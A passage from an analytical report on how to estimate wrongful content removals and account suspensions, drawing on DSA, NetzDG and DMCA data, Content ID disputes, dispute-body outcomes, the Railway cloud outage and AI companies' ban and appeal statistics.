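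Information about automation is unreliable too. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that X submitted no automated actions to the database, although its transparency reports described some. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the database's automation field to compare the error rates of software and human reviewers.

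*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found other errors that should have been easy to catch. Some records were duplicates, probably caused by the database itself. Others, from TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn, gave a moderation date earlier than the post's publication date. Comparing the two dates would have caught the date errors.

Later audits found that problems persisted. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), which examined moderation during an election, cites earlier work showing that social networks formally met the filing requirements but left out many useful optional details. The EU has since introduced standard templates for platforms' own reports. *Disarranged Harmonization* compared those reports with the database in May 2026 and still found inconsistencies in how often platforms said they had used automation. The comparison was difficult partly because the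 two sources categorize automation differently, so the researchers first had to combine partly and fully automated decisions.

### How much removal the law explains

In the second half of 2020, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram together removed 75,637 items after NetzDG complaints. They attributed 2,160 of these removals, or 2.9 percent, to the criminal offenses listed in the act. These posts had passed review under the companies' own rules, so most would probably have stayed up if no law had applied. But some might have come down even without NetzDG, because EU rules in place since 2000 already exposed hosts to liability for illegal material they knew about and left up.

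The other 73,477 removals are harder to attribute. All of the removed content broke company rules, and other users might have reported much of it through the ordinary form. Google thought that a simpler complaint form, rather than NetzDG, had caused much of the increase in reports on YouTube, but the act itself required networks to make complaining easy.

The full 75,637 is therefore closer to an upper limit for removals that followed complaints. It excludes posts that networks found on their own and removed under rules they had broadened because of legal pressure. The reports also don't include how many of the removed posts were lawful.

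The DSA offers no comparable range. Its database opened only after the law began to apply to the largest platforms, so it has no earlier figures. Platforms can also attribute removals prompted by the law to their own terms, as they could under NetzDG.

Compute providers could produce equally ambiguous records. A provider that suspends a customer because it fears liability can cite its terms of service, and published totals would then make the suspension look like routine enforcement. To detect a new law's influence, regulators would need to know what prompted each suspension, such as a complaint, an automated alert or a government request, both before and after the law took effect.

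## Appeals and surveys of the people affected

The reversal rate, the share of appealed removals that a reviewer overturns, can differ greatly from the error rate, the share of all removals that were wrong. Suppose a host removes a million items, the people who posted them appeal 1 percent of the removals, and half of those appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 50 percent, and appeals have proved 5,000 mistakes. If everyone with a good case appealed, those are the only mistakes, and the error rate is 0.5 percent. If every unchallenged removal was also wrong, there were 995,000 mistakes, and the error rate is 99.5 percent.

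In general, if a is the share of removals that people appeal, r is the reversal rate, and u is the share of unappealed removals that were wrong, then

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u.

Platforms publish r and sometimes a, but nobody outside them knows u, and when a is 1 percent the formula's result depends almost entirely on u. We can't assume u equals r, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which pushes r above the true error rate. But if appealing is free and takes one click, people who plainly broke the rules will appeal too, and r will fall even though the host's accuracy hasn't changed. The formula also assumes that every reversal corrects a real mistake, but several of the procedures below let a user win because the other side failed to respond.

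### Counter-notices and Content ID

Anyone can request a copyright removal through YouTube's public web form, and some copyright owners also have access to more powerful tools. For the second half of 2023, YouTube reported counter-notices against 7.5 percent of the removals requested through the public form, compared with less than 2 percent for two of the restricted tools. In 2025 the public form's share was 9.9 percent, or about 267,000 counter-notices, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

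YouTube rejects most counter-notices before the complainant sees them. It checks whether each one is complete and explains the uploader's right to use the material. In late 2023 it rejected 75.8 percent and forwarded 21.4 percent. Some of the rejected notices lacked a postal address, which the law requires, and others argued only that the uploader had credited the copyright owner. Fewer than 1 percent of all counter-notices led to a lawsuit, so complainants did not sue over at least 95 percent of the forwarded ones. YouTube restores the video in such cases.

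If YouTube forwarded the same share of counter-notices for every removal tool, about 1.6 percent of the removals requested through the public form led to a forwarded counter-notice. This roughly measures how often the DMCA procedure restores a video, but the rate of mistaken removals could be lower or higher. It could be lower because a copyright owner with a valid claim may decide that a video is not worth a federal lawsuit, and higher because an uploader with a valid license may not know how to fill in the counter-notice form.

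Content ID accounts for over 99 percent of copyright actions on YouTube. Copyright owners supply reference recordings, and software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it automatically blocks the video, tracks its audience or sends its advertising revenue to the owner, depending on the owner's choice. Owners took the revenue in more than 90 percent of claims in 2025, so most claims cost the uploader money and leave the video online.

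Content ID made 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them (0.51 percent) and won 67.4 percent of those disputes, or about 8.7 million. The digital rights group EFF reported that uploaders won 60 percent of disputes in the first half of 2021.

These wins are weaker evidence of error than they look. The copyright owner who made the claim also decides the dispute, and the uploader wins if the owner drops the claim or does not reply within 30 days. An owner who does not reply may have recognized a mistake or may never have looked at the dispute. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* questions whether a 30-day wait should count as a decision in the uploader's favor. In Berkowitz's (2023) small study of 29 claims, owners conceded 8 disputes and let the other 21 expire.

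A lost dispute is just as hard to interpret. Uploaders lost 1.4 million disputes over claims made in late 2023 and did not appeal 94 percent of them. Those who did appeal won 54 percent of the time, a figure that includes some uploaders who were allowed to skip the dispute stage. In 2025, uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75 percent of the time. Many of those who gave up might therefore have won on appeal. But appealing is risky, because the copyright owner can respond with a formal takedown request. If that succeeds, the uploader loses the video and receives a copyright strike, which counts toward closing the channel.

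*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes a direct test of Content ID's mistakes, in which researchers uploaded music whose copyright status they knew and recorded which videos the system flagged. An earlier abstract, *Out of Tune?* (Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert), reports several thousand test videos. The software generally identified the music correctly, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because the ownership records were incomplete or unverified. YouTube does not ask owners when a copyright expires, so a composition can keep attracting claims after it enters the public domain. The system also missed many valid claims, flagging about 90 percent of works from major labels but only about half of the others.

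The researchers chose the test videos, so their result does not mean that half of all claims are wrong. Ordinary uploads may contain far more current hits and far fewer old waltzes. But the audit suggests that the 0.51 percent of claims that uploaders dispute is a poor measure of error. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of the claims made in 2025 were wrong, that would be 125 million claims, and disputes would have corrected at most 7 percent of them.

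### Complaints to platforms under the DSA

The DSA has produced far more appeals than the DMCA's counter-notice procedure. In the DSA's first two years, users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaints systems, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the newest figures, for July to December 2025, the largest platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1 percent, according to Maynard's tally of their standardized reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

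The average conceals enormous differences, as these examples show.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without saying how any of them ended, so they are not in the 45.3 million.

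Success rates on appeal depend heavily on the procedure, so they don't show that SHEIN, an online clothing retailer, makes ten times as many mistakes as YouTube. A marketplace may take down a listing until the seller proves that the product is genuine, then routinely restore it. YouTube reports that its users won 67 percent of Content ID disputes but under 10 percent of DSA complaints. YouTube decides the DSA complaints, whereas a copyright owner decides a Content ID dispute and loses if it doesn't respond.

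YouTube also seems to receive many complaints that it considers unfounded. In the second half of 2025, platforms imposed about 1.65 million suspensions under the DSA's rule against repeated unfounded complaints, and YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of them. Platforms imposed only 438 suspensions for unfounded notices. YouTube may be filtering out spam, or it may be dismissing legitimate complaints too readily. Its report cannot show which, because the company judges both the complaint and the person making it.

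Even when a reversal under the DSA corrects a real mistake, it seldom corrects over-removal in the legal sense. The Commission reported that 99 percent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms, so most reversals presumably concerned those terms rather than the law. Some reversals correct a failure to remove a post, because people who report a post can complain when the platform leaves it up.

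The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made binding Meta's promises to simplify reporting and appeals on Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the form for reporting illegal content, and that Meta has four months to cut this to two. If Meta's reversal rate changes next year, the reason may simply be that different people are complaining.

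### Outcomes at independent dispute bodies

Users who lose an internal complaint can go to one of eleven certified out-of-court bodies, but few do. According to Maynard, users submitted 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5 percent of them against the platform. For the first half of the year, the Commission had reported that rate as 52 percent on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

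A large part of the 85.5 percent probably comes from cases in which nobody examined the disputed post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, asks the platform for the post and checks whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can rule for the user by default. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, 7,378 of them by default. In the rest, it examined the material and overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times and upheld it 1,193 times. Users therefore won 88 percent of all cases, but only 59 percent of those in which the centre examined the material.

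| Type of dispute | Decisions | Reviewed on the merits | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | Over 3,200 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The centre's headline figure of 59 percent mostly reflects under-removal rather than excessive deletion. Of the 1,714 decisions overturned on the merits, about 1,350 concerned posts that platforms had left online, many of them hate speech reported by campaign groups, and about 300 concerned posts that platforms had removed.

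Because of the defaults, the platform's error rate in the removals that the centre decided could be anywhere from about 17 percent, if it was right in every default, to about 84 percent, if it was wrong in every one. A platform may be more willing to send posts that support its decision, in which case the 52 percent is too low. It may also fail to find old posts for technical reasons unrelated to who was right. All of these cases come from users determined enough to find the centre and fill in its form.

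The data are worst for suspended accounts, where disputes most resemble those over suspending an AI customer. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the material in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not locate the post, or sent only the user's profile description. Even when they cooperated, the centre saw the last post before the suspension but not necessarily the earlier violations that led to it. *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple reversed 8 of the 370 account terminations that users appealed, or about 2 percent, compared with 35 percent of the suspensions that the centre reviewed. Neither sample is good evidence about accounts whose owners never appealed, and figures on appeals against bans from AI services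 have the same limitation.

Results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, look worse for platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of completed cases, and in 72.1 percent of those that received substantive legal review. Where it needed to see restricted content, it decided 66 percent of cases by default because information was missing, nearly always for the user. Two of the writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in showing that platforms need outside help. The split between default decisions and reviewed cases, which they report openly, still matters more than this conflict of interest.

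Users who win may still not get their content or accounts back, because the rulings do not bind platforms. Eder and colleagues report that users of User Rights got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7 percent against Meta. A default decision against Meta can therefore count as a reversal in the statistics even if the account stays closed.

The price of a complaint also affects who wins. The refundable fee in Fiala and Husovec's experiment discouraged weak cases. The DSA allows a small fee, but Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, found that all eleven dispute bodies are now free for users. Users choose where to take a dispute, so a body that charges loses business to free ones. Hungary's regulator abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Platforms pay for each case whether they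 win or lose. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei argue that this rewards bodies for handling many disputes rather than for handling them well.

Sullivan and colleagues write from the perspective of an industry partnership whose members pay these bills, but they are right that Europe has not adopted the system Fiala and Husovec tested, so the accuracy gains in that experiment may not carry over. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, also lists fees among five problem areas, along with the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions.

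### Intentions, recollections and behavior

Surveys, unlike platform reports, can reach people who never appeal. In 2019 Jon Penney, a legal scholar, presented 1,296 people with hypothetical scenarios in which they or a friend received notice of a copyright takedown. Only 34 percent said they would challenge a takedown they believed was mistaken, according to Keller's overview for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Women and people with strong concerns about privacy were less willing than others to do so. The concern about privacy is reasonable, because the complainant receives the name and address that a counter-notice requires.

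Estimates of the missing u based on this figure are unreliable, because people also challenge correct removals, and answering a questionnaire does not require finding a counter-notice form or risking a lawsuit. If 34 percent of uploaders challenged wrongful removals and nobody challenged correct ones, YouTube's counter-notice rate of 7.5 percent in late 2023 would mean that 7.5 / 0.34, or about 22 percent, of removals through the public form were wrong. Using only the counter-notices that YouTube forwarded gives less than 5 percent.

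Willingness to appeal also depends on the chance of success. The students in Fiala and Husovec's experiment challenged far more takedowns once they could appeal to a reliable outside body. An appeal rate from one system therefore can't be applied to another.

France's culture ministry asked about real events. Its 2020 report surveyed a representative sample of internet users over 15. A third had shared other people's audio or video on platforms, and 13 percent of those had had at least one upload blocked. Of the people with a blocked upload, 58 percent had contested the most recent block, and 56 percent of those challenges had succeeded. Communia, a European group that campaigns for the public domain, multiplied the figures:

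0.33 × 0.13 × 0.58 × 0.56 ≈ 1.4 percent of French internet users,

or more than 700,000 people who had suffered an unjustified block.

Among surveyed people who had had an upload blocked, 32 percent had challenged their most recent block and won, 26 percent had challenged it and lost, and 42 percent had not challenged it. If the outcomes of the challenges were all correct, between 32 and 74 percent of these blocks were mistakes, depending on how many of the unchallenged ones were. The survey counts each person once, so a heavy uploader with fifty justified blocks has no more weight than someone with a single mistaken one. People may also remember a block they challenged better than one they ignored.

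The French users contested blocks far more often than YouTube's uploaders dispute Content ID claims, most likely because they had more at stake. A blocked upload is useless to the person who made it, while most Content ID claims only redirect advertising revenue, and many uploaders earn none.

Takedowns can also affect what people post later. In Penney's survey, 75 percent of respondents said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online after a takedown, and 72 percent said they would be less likely to share material they had created themselves. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, interviewed social media creators and found that most censored themselves, avoided some material or altered their work before posting it, because they feared copyright penalties and could not use the appeals process. Counts of removals do not include material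 that creators leave out for this reason.

Observed behavior has changed much less than the survey answers suggest. Researchers at the Citizens and Technology Lab and Citizen Lab used the Lumen archive to find nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts targeted by a DMCA request. After receiving a notice, these accounts posted 3.2 percent fewer tweets, a statistically significant drop.

The two results are compatible because Penney measured how many people expected to hold back at all, while the Twitter study measured how much accounts posted on average. That average could fall by about 3.2 percent if 75 percent of people each dropped a few tweets on a sensitive subject, or if one account in thirty went silent. The Twitter researchers had not yet analyzed what the tweets were about, so some of the missing tweets may have been pirated clips that the law was meant to discourage.

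## Wrongful suspensions in cloud and AI services

When a cloud company suspends a customer by mistake, the customer can lose a website, a database or a whole business system rather than a single post. Most of these suspensions come from providers looking for fraud, stolen passwords and breaches of their own rules, and have little to do with takedown laws. Providers may act before the customer has a chance to explain.

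### How providers detect abuse

People can use expensive machines without paying for them by using a stolen card or opening one free trial after another, so providers watch for suspicious payments and for groups of accounts that seem to belong to one person. In November 2026, Google wrongly disabled the account of a developer called Noah. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's notice accused him of using several accounts together to break its rules and suggested that a bot might have created this one. Noah attributed the ban to starting a trial after leaving the account idle for a long time.

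Providers also look at how customers use the machines. Cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing repetitive calculations, keeps processors busy for long periods and is most profitable when the miner doesn't pay for the computing. Training an AI model can look the same, so heavy use alone doesn't show that a customer is mining. A sudden change in use may mean that someone has stolen the customer's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account. Other warnings come from outside, such as a copyright owner's complaint about a customer.

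AI companies and file-storage services also examine content. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes two checks for child sexual abuse images. One compares the digital fingerprint (hash) of each upload with those of known images, so it can find only copies. The other uses a classifier, software trained to recognize a type of content, to find uncatalogued images, which a human moderator then reviews. Because a classifier assesses new images, it can wrongly flag an innocent photograph as abuse. In cases that became public in 2022, Google closed the accounts of fathers after its scanning flagged photographs they had taken of their sons for a doctor.

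All these methods may find a single bad file or job, but the provider often acts on the whole account. A thief who has the password can reach everything in the account, so closing one service may not stop the theft. A provider that does not look inside its customers' machines may also be unable to tell which job is causing the trouble. Companies also keep customers' records by account. OpenAI's report describes an automated system that counts each account's violations, sends warnings, and can eventually close one service or the entire account.

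Narrower measures can still affect a lot of innocent work. A service account is a login used by programs instead of people. If its key leaks, disabling the account shuts the thief out immediately but also interrupts every workload that relies on it, as EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) points out.

### The Railway outage

Railway runs applications for other developers. In May 2026 it had more than three million users and kept their workloads on its own hardware, Railway Metal, and on machines rented from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 19 May, Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account in an automated action that also affected many other customers. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's report on the outage, gives the following sequence of events.

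| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures and alerts engineers |
| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the machines stay off |
| 22:35 | Workloads on AWS and Railway Metal start to become unreachable |
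| 23:54 | All storage disks are ready again |
| 01:38 | Railway's network carries traffic again |
| 02:47 | GitHub, which stores many customers' code, starts limiting Railway's requests |
| 04:00 | The dashboard and other main services work |
| 06:14 | Railway ends the emergency response and monitors the recovery |

The written account accompanying this timeline dates the suspension to 22:20, one minute after Railway's engineers found it. The suspension must have begun earlier, probably by 22:10, when the alarms went off. It lasted at least 10 minutes and probably 19 or more, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

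Restoring the account did not restart what had been running in it. The disks, machines and network each had to recover separately, and Railway then held back new deployments to keep the backlog from overwhelming its systems. The outage had also erased temporary data, so Railway's servers sent GitHub a burst of repeated requests. GitHub limited these requests, which stopped some users from logging in. When Khanduri and De Arkland published the report, they were still waiting for Google to confirm whether it had caused part of the delay.

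The outage spread to applications hosted outside Google because of a weakness in Railway's own design. The servers that receive visitors' traffic rely on a list of where each application is running, which they fetched from a system hosted only at Google. They kept temporary copies of the list, so applications on AWS and Railway Metal worked normally at first. The copies began to expire at 22:35, six minutes after Google had lifted the suspension. At the worst point, nobody could reach any Railway workload, although the ones outside Google were still running.

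This was large-scale collateral suspension, since Railway's users had no part in whatever prompted Google's action. They could not fetch their database backups while the dashboard was down, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*, and one business made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. Companies often spread their systems over several data centers to survive a fire or a power cut, but InfoQ notes that this does not protect them when the provider suspends the account that controls them all.

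Railway accepted full responsibility for the design that let one supplier's decision stop its whole platform. It planned to spread its databases across AWS and its own hardware and keep Google only as a backup.

Google did not publicly explain the suspension. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) comes closest to an explanation, reporting without a named source that Google had found a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users beforehand. Railway's report states that Google contacted no individual customers first. Both accounts could be true if Google sent a general warning that nobody at Railway recognized as urgent, but neither company has published the messages.

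Railway hosts software for millions of people, so one of its users could well have been mining. In that case, the detector would have correctly flagged a job but wrongly attributed it to Railway as a whole. Sharwood (2026), in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*, quotes a Railway engineer, Angelo Saraceno, who suspected that Railway had somehow triggered an enforcement rule. Saraceno also complained that Google's support team took an hour to engage. This is hard to reconcile with the restoration of access at 22:29, unless someone outside the support team lifted the suspension.

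Railway was also a valuable customer, spending about $2 million a month with Google, according to The Stack. In theory a provider should hesitate before suspending a customer who pays that much, but an automated system accounts for a customer's value only if its designers build that in. Google's staff seem to have corrected the mistake quickly once they knew of it, which suggests that a short human review before suspending the largest accounts would have prevented it, though such a rule would not help small customers.

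Some cloud outages that look like suspensions have other causes. In 2024 Google deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in two regions at once. The Stack reports that Google's staff had left a setting blank, which gave the service a fixed term and scheduled it for automatic deletion. UniSuper recovered its data from a backup it kept elsewhere, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). The case shows how much a provider's error can destroy, but not how accurately providers detect abuse.

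### False alarms and stolen credentials

SSLMate, a small company that helps customers manage their websites' security certificates, lost access to Google Cloud three times in about a year. Its owner describes the suspensions in *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025). SSLMate used Google Cloud mainly to connect to its customers' Google accounts, so each suspension broke those connections.

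The first suspension, in 2024, came without notice, and Ayer did not learn of it right away because the errors appeared only on the customers' screens. Google's support staff told him to write from the account's email address, but Google had disabled that address, so his message bounced. When he wrote from another one, the staff at first refused to discuss the case. They also asked for his project IDs, which he could see only by logging in. He regained access, lost it again the next day, and got it back about 19 hours later.

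After the second suspension, in October 2025, Google reinstated the projects "based on information" that Ayer had supposedly provided. A week later it suspended most of them again, this time offering an appeal form. Ayer appealed on Friday, and on Sunday Google notified him by automated email that it had suspended everything. Google restored the projects on Monday, shortly after his article reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers, but it never told him what SSLMate had done wrong.

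Publicity may also have helped Noah, whose post about his disabled account reached millions. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". Google attributed it to automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and denied that it had anything to do with his use of AI. *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (IANS, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, confirmed this. Sharma notes that most customers have only the appeal form. Cases that reach the press are therefore weak evidence of how quickly providers correct ordinary mistakes.

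Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained the same weekend that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and then led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the program that pays video makers, though neither was related to the purchase. He kept his email and files, though many people who shared the story thought he had lost them.

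Google responded to the complaints by promising to let more people recover their accounts by text message. It also said that someone who misuses Gemini, its AI model, or Antigravity, its coding app, normally loses only that service, after a warning. This policy applies to people who break an AI product's rules, so it does not help a customer whom the security system wrongly flags as a thief.

A provider can correctly detect abuse and still suspend an innocent customer. In *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ikard recounts how Google suspended a company's project for activity "consistent with hijacking". Someone had used Google's AI models through the project without permission, but the project also contained the system that ran the company's online retail business. The company deleted its keys and passed the required security checks, but more than a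 week later the project was still locked. The lock also prevented staff from reading the logs that would have shown what the intruder did.

This account comes only from the customer, who accepts that Google had to stop the unauthorized use but objects to how long the suspension lasted and how much it covered. Ikard asks for limited access during a review, so that a customer can change keys, switch off the affected service and inspect the records. A study that counted only false alarms would leave out this case, because the alarm was correct.

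A single theft can put many customers in this position. In October 2026 attackers broke into Railway's systems and obtained secrets that customers had stored there, affecting up to 1.85 percent of workspaces, or about 100,000, according to Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the thieves used stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in AI charges. To an AI company, that use would have appeared to come from the customers, so a provider that stopped the thieves by closing every account involved would also have punished the customers whose keys were stolen.

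We don't have a rate of wrongful suspensions for any of these cases. To calculate the precision of Google's action in May, we would need to know how many accounts it suspended and how many of them were mining, but neither Railway's report nor the press coverage gives those numbers. Google describes false positives in its anti-hijacking systems as rare, but even a rare error can affect many people when a system watches a very large number of accounts.

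### Bans and appeals at AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does publish the total numbers of accounts banned, appeals received and bans overturned in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table combines these figures with those from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Reversal rate | Overturned share of all bans |
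|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and the reversal rate more than tripled. The simplest explanation is that it made more mistakes as it banned more accounts. But its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or a faulty detector may have produced a batch of bans that were easy to identify and reverse.

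About 3.5 percent of banned users appealed in each of the last two periods. If most of the additional bans had been of fake accounts created in bulk, we would expect that share to fall, since people who make thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal each ban. But they may also have automated their appeals.

As with removals on social networks, the error rate depends mostly on how many of the people who did not appeal were wrongly banned. If all of them deserved their bans, about 0.4 percent of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. If their bans were wrong as often as the appealed bans, the figure is 10.6 percent, or 1.2 million accounts. The true number could be higher if many people with good cases gave up.

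The totals also combine very different offenses. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy, accounts created in countries it doesn't serve, and other breaches of its terms. A false positive would mean something different for each, since a mistake about a user's location isn't evidence of how well the company recognizes dangerous requests. The totals don't separate individual subscribers from businesses that build products on Claude, and those businesses are much closer to a compute provider's customers.

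Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains in its overview that the company detects violations with classifiers built from its Claude models, and that several classifiers can monitor the same conversation for different kinds of harm. The overview gives no error rate for the classifiers.

OpenAI's main page for such data, *Trust & transparency*, gives the number of government requests for user data and of reports about child abuse, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company files separate figures under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI recorded warnings under the heading for suspensions and counted every action separately when one piece of content led to several. Reading the total as the number of suspended customers would therefore overstate how many were suspended.

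In its DSA report for 2024, the company addressed accuracy partly by citing a new moderation model that scored 42 percent better than the old one on an internal test of how well a model finds violations without flagging innocent material. This relative improvement does not show how often either model was wrong. The model also only screens content, whereas human reviewers typically judged the violations that led to account closures. The report gives no error rate for those closures.

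Human review of individual violations does not protect customers from a fault elsewhere in the system. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended accounts by mistake, cutting people off from ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI said only that "some" accounts were affected, in a statement reproduced in PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake*. IsDown's outage record, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), gives the length of the outage as 2.8 hours in one place and about 17 hours in another.

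Some users were locked out for longer. In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, rvarella described being banned that day and then having the appeal rejected automatically. A support agent confirmed that a known fault had closed some accounts wrongly, but later wrote that a review had upheld this ban and that the company would not explain why. Outsiders cannot tell whether rvarella had broken the rules or was banned because of the fault.

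In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an agent acknowledged that OpenAI might have handled one user's appeal before it had fixed the wider problem. Such an appeal can fail if the reviewer relies on the same faulty record that led to the ban, and the reversal rate then understates the number of mistakes. More users complained of wrongful closures on 25 and 26 June. One, in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, quoted an email in which OpenAI admitted the mistake and apologized.

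Companies also differ in what banned customers can still access. Anthropic lets individual subscribers banned under its usage policy log in to export their data. OpenAI referred rvarella to a separate privacy form, and Ikard's company could not access its project at all. Letting customers retrieve their data greatly reduces the harm when a ban is wrong.

### What a wrongful suspension costs the provider

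Removal immunity protects a provider from any duty to compensate a wrongly suspended customer, but not from losing that customer's business. A contract can give the provider much the same protection by allowing it to suspend on suspicion alone, or by capping damages at a few months' fees. Google's terms for Antigravity, for example, allow it to suspend users who connect through other companies' coding tools. A customer who has agreed to such a term will find it hard to argue that a suspension on that ground was wrongful.

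In the earlier example of the removal threshold, a wrongful removal cost the host 20 (C), including 19 for the customer's legal claim, and leaving a violation alone cost 80 (L). Immunity lowered the threshold from 20 to 1.2 percent. If the contract has already reduced the legal claim to 2, C is 3, and immunity lowers the threshold only from 3.6 percent (3 / 83) to 1.2 percent. If the provider also expects to lose 10 in future business, C is 13, and immunity lowers the threshold from about 14 percent (13 / 93) to about 12 percent (11 / 91).

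A new immunity would therefore matter most where customers have strong contracts and can sue for large losses, and would add little where the contract already gives the provider broad discretion. Big customers are the most likely to have negotiated better terms, and they can also punish a provider by moving their business elsewhere, as Railway did when it decided to keep Google only as a backup. Small customers may be unable to negotiate terms or to move.

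But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Google's decision harmed Railway's users, who had not rented anything from Google, so a limit in Railway's contract with Google would not necessarily apply to them. An immunity that covers claims by any person, like the one in section 512(g) of the DMCA, would protect the provider against their claims too. That may add little protection, because it is doubtful that users who have no contract with the provider could sue it anyway.

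### Liability for refusing to cut customers off

A provider also has to weigh what it risks by keeping a customer it has been warned about. The US Supreme Court ruled on that question for copyright in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026. Cox sells internet access to millions of homes and businesses. Record companies sued it in 2018 because it kept serving subscribers they had repeatedly accused of sharing music illegally.

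The record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) describes their complaint that Cox gave subscribers 14 chances and quickly reactivated accounts it had cut off. The companies were therefore alleging under-removal.

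According to Broadband Breakfast, Cox replied that the accounts with the most notices often belonged to regional internet providers, universities, hotels and military housing. Most people using those connections had not pirated anything, and a notice identifies the connection but not the person who used it. Cutting off a university because of a few students would be a collateral suspension much like Railway's.

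*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Cox could not rely on any of the DMCA's protections because an earlier ruling had found that it lacked a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The appeals court rejected one ground for the verdict because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and so did not profit directly from piracy. But it upheld the other, contributory infringement, reasoning that Cox had kept serving people it knew would use the service to infringe.

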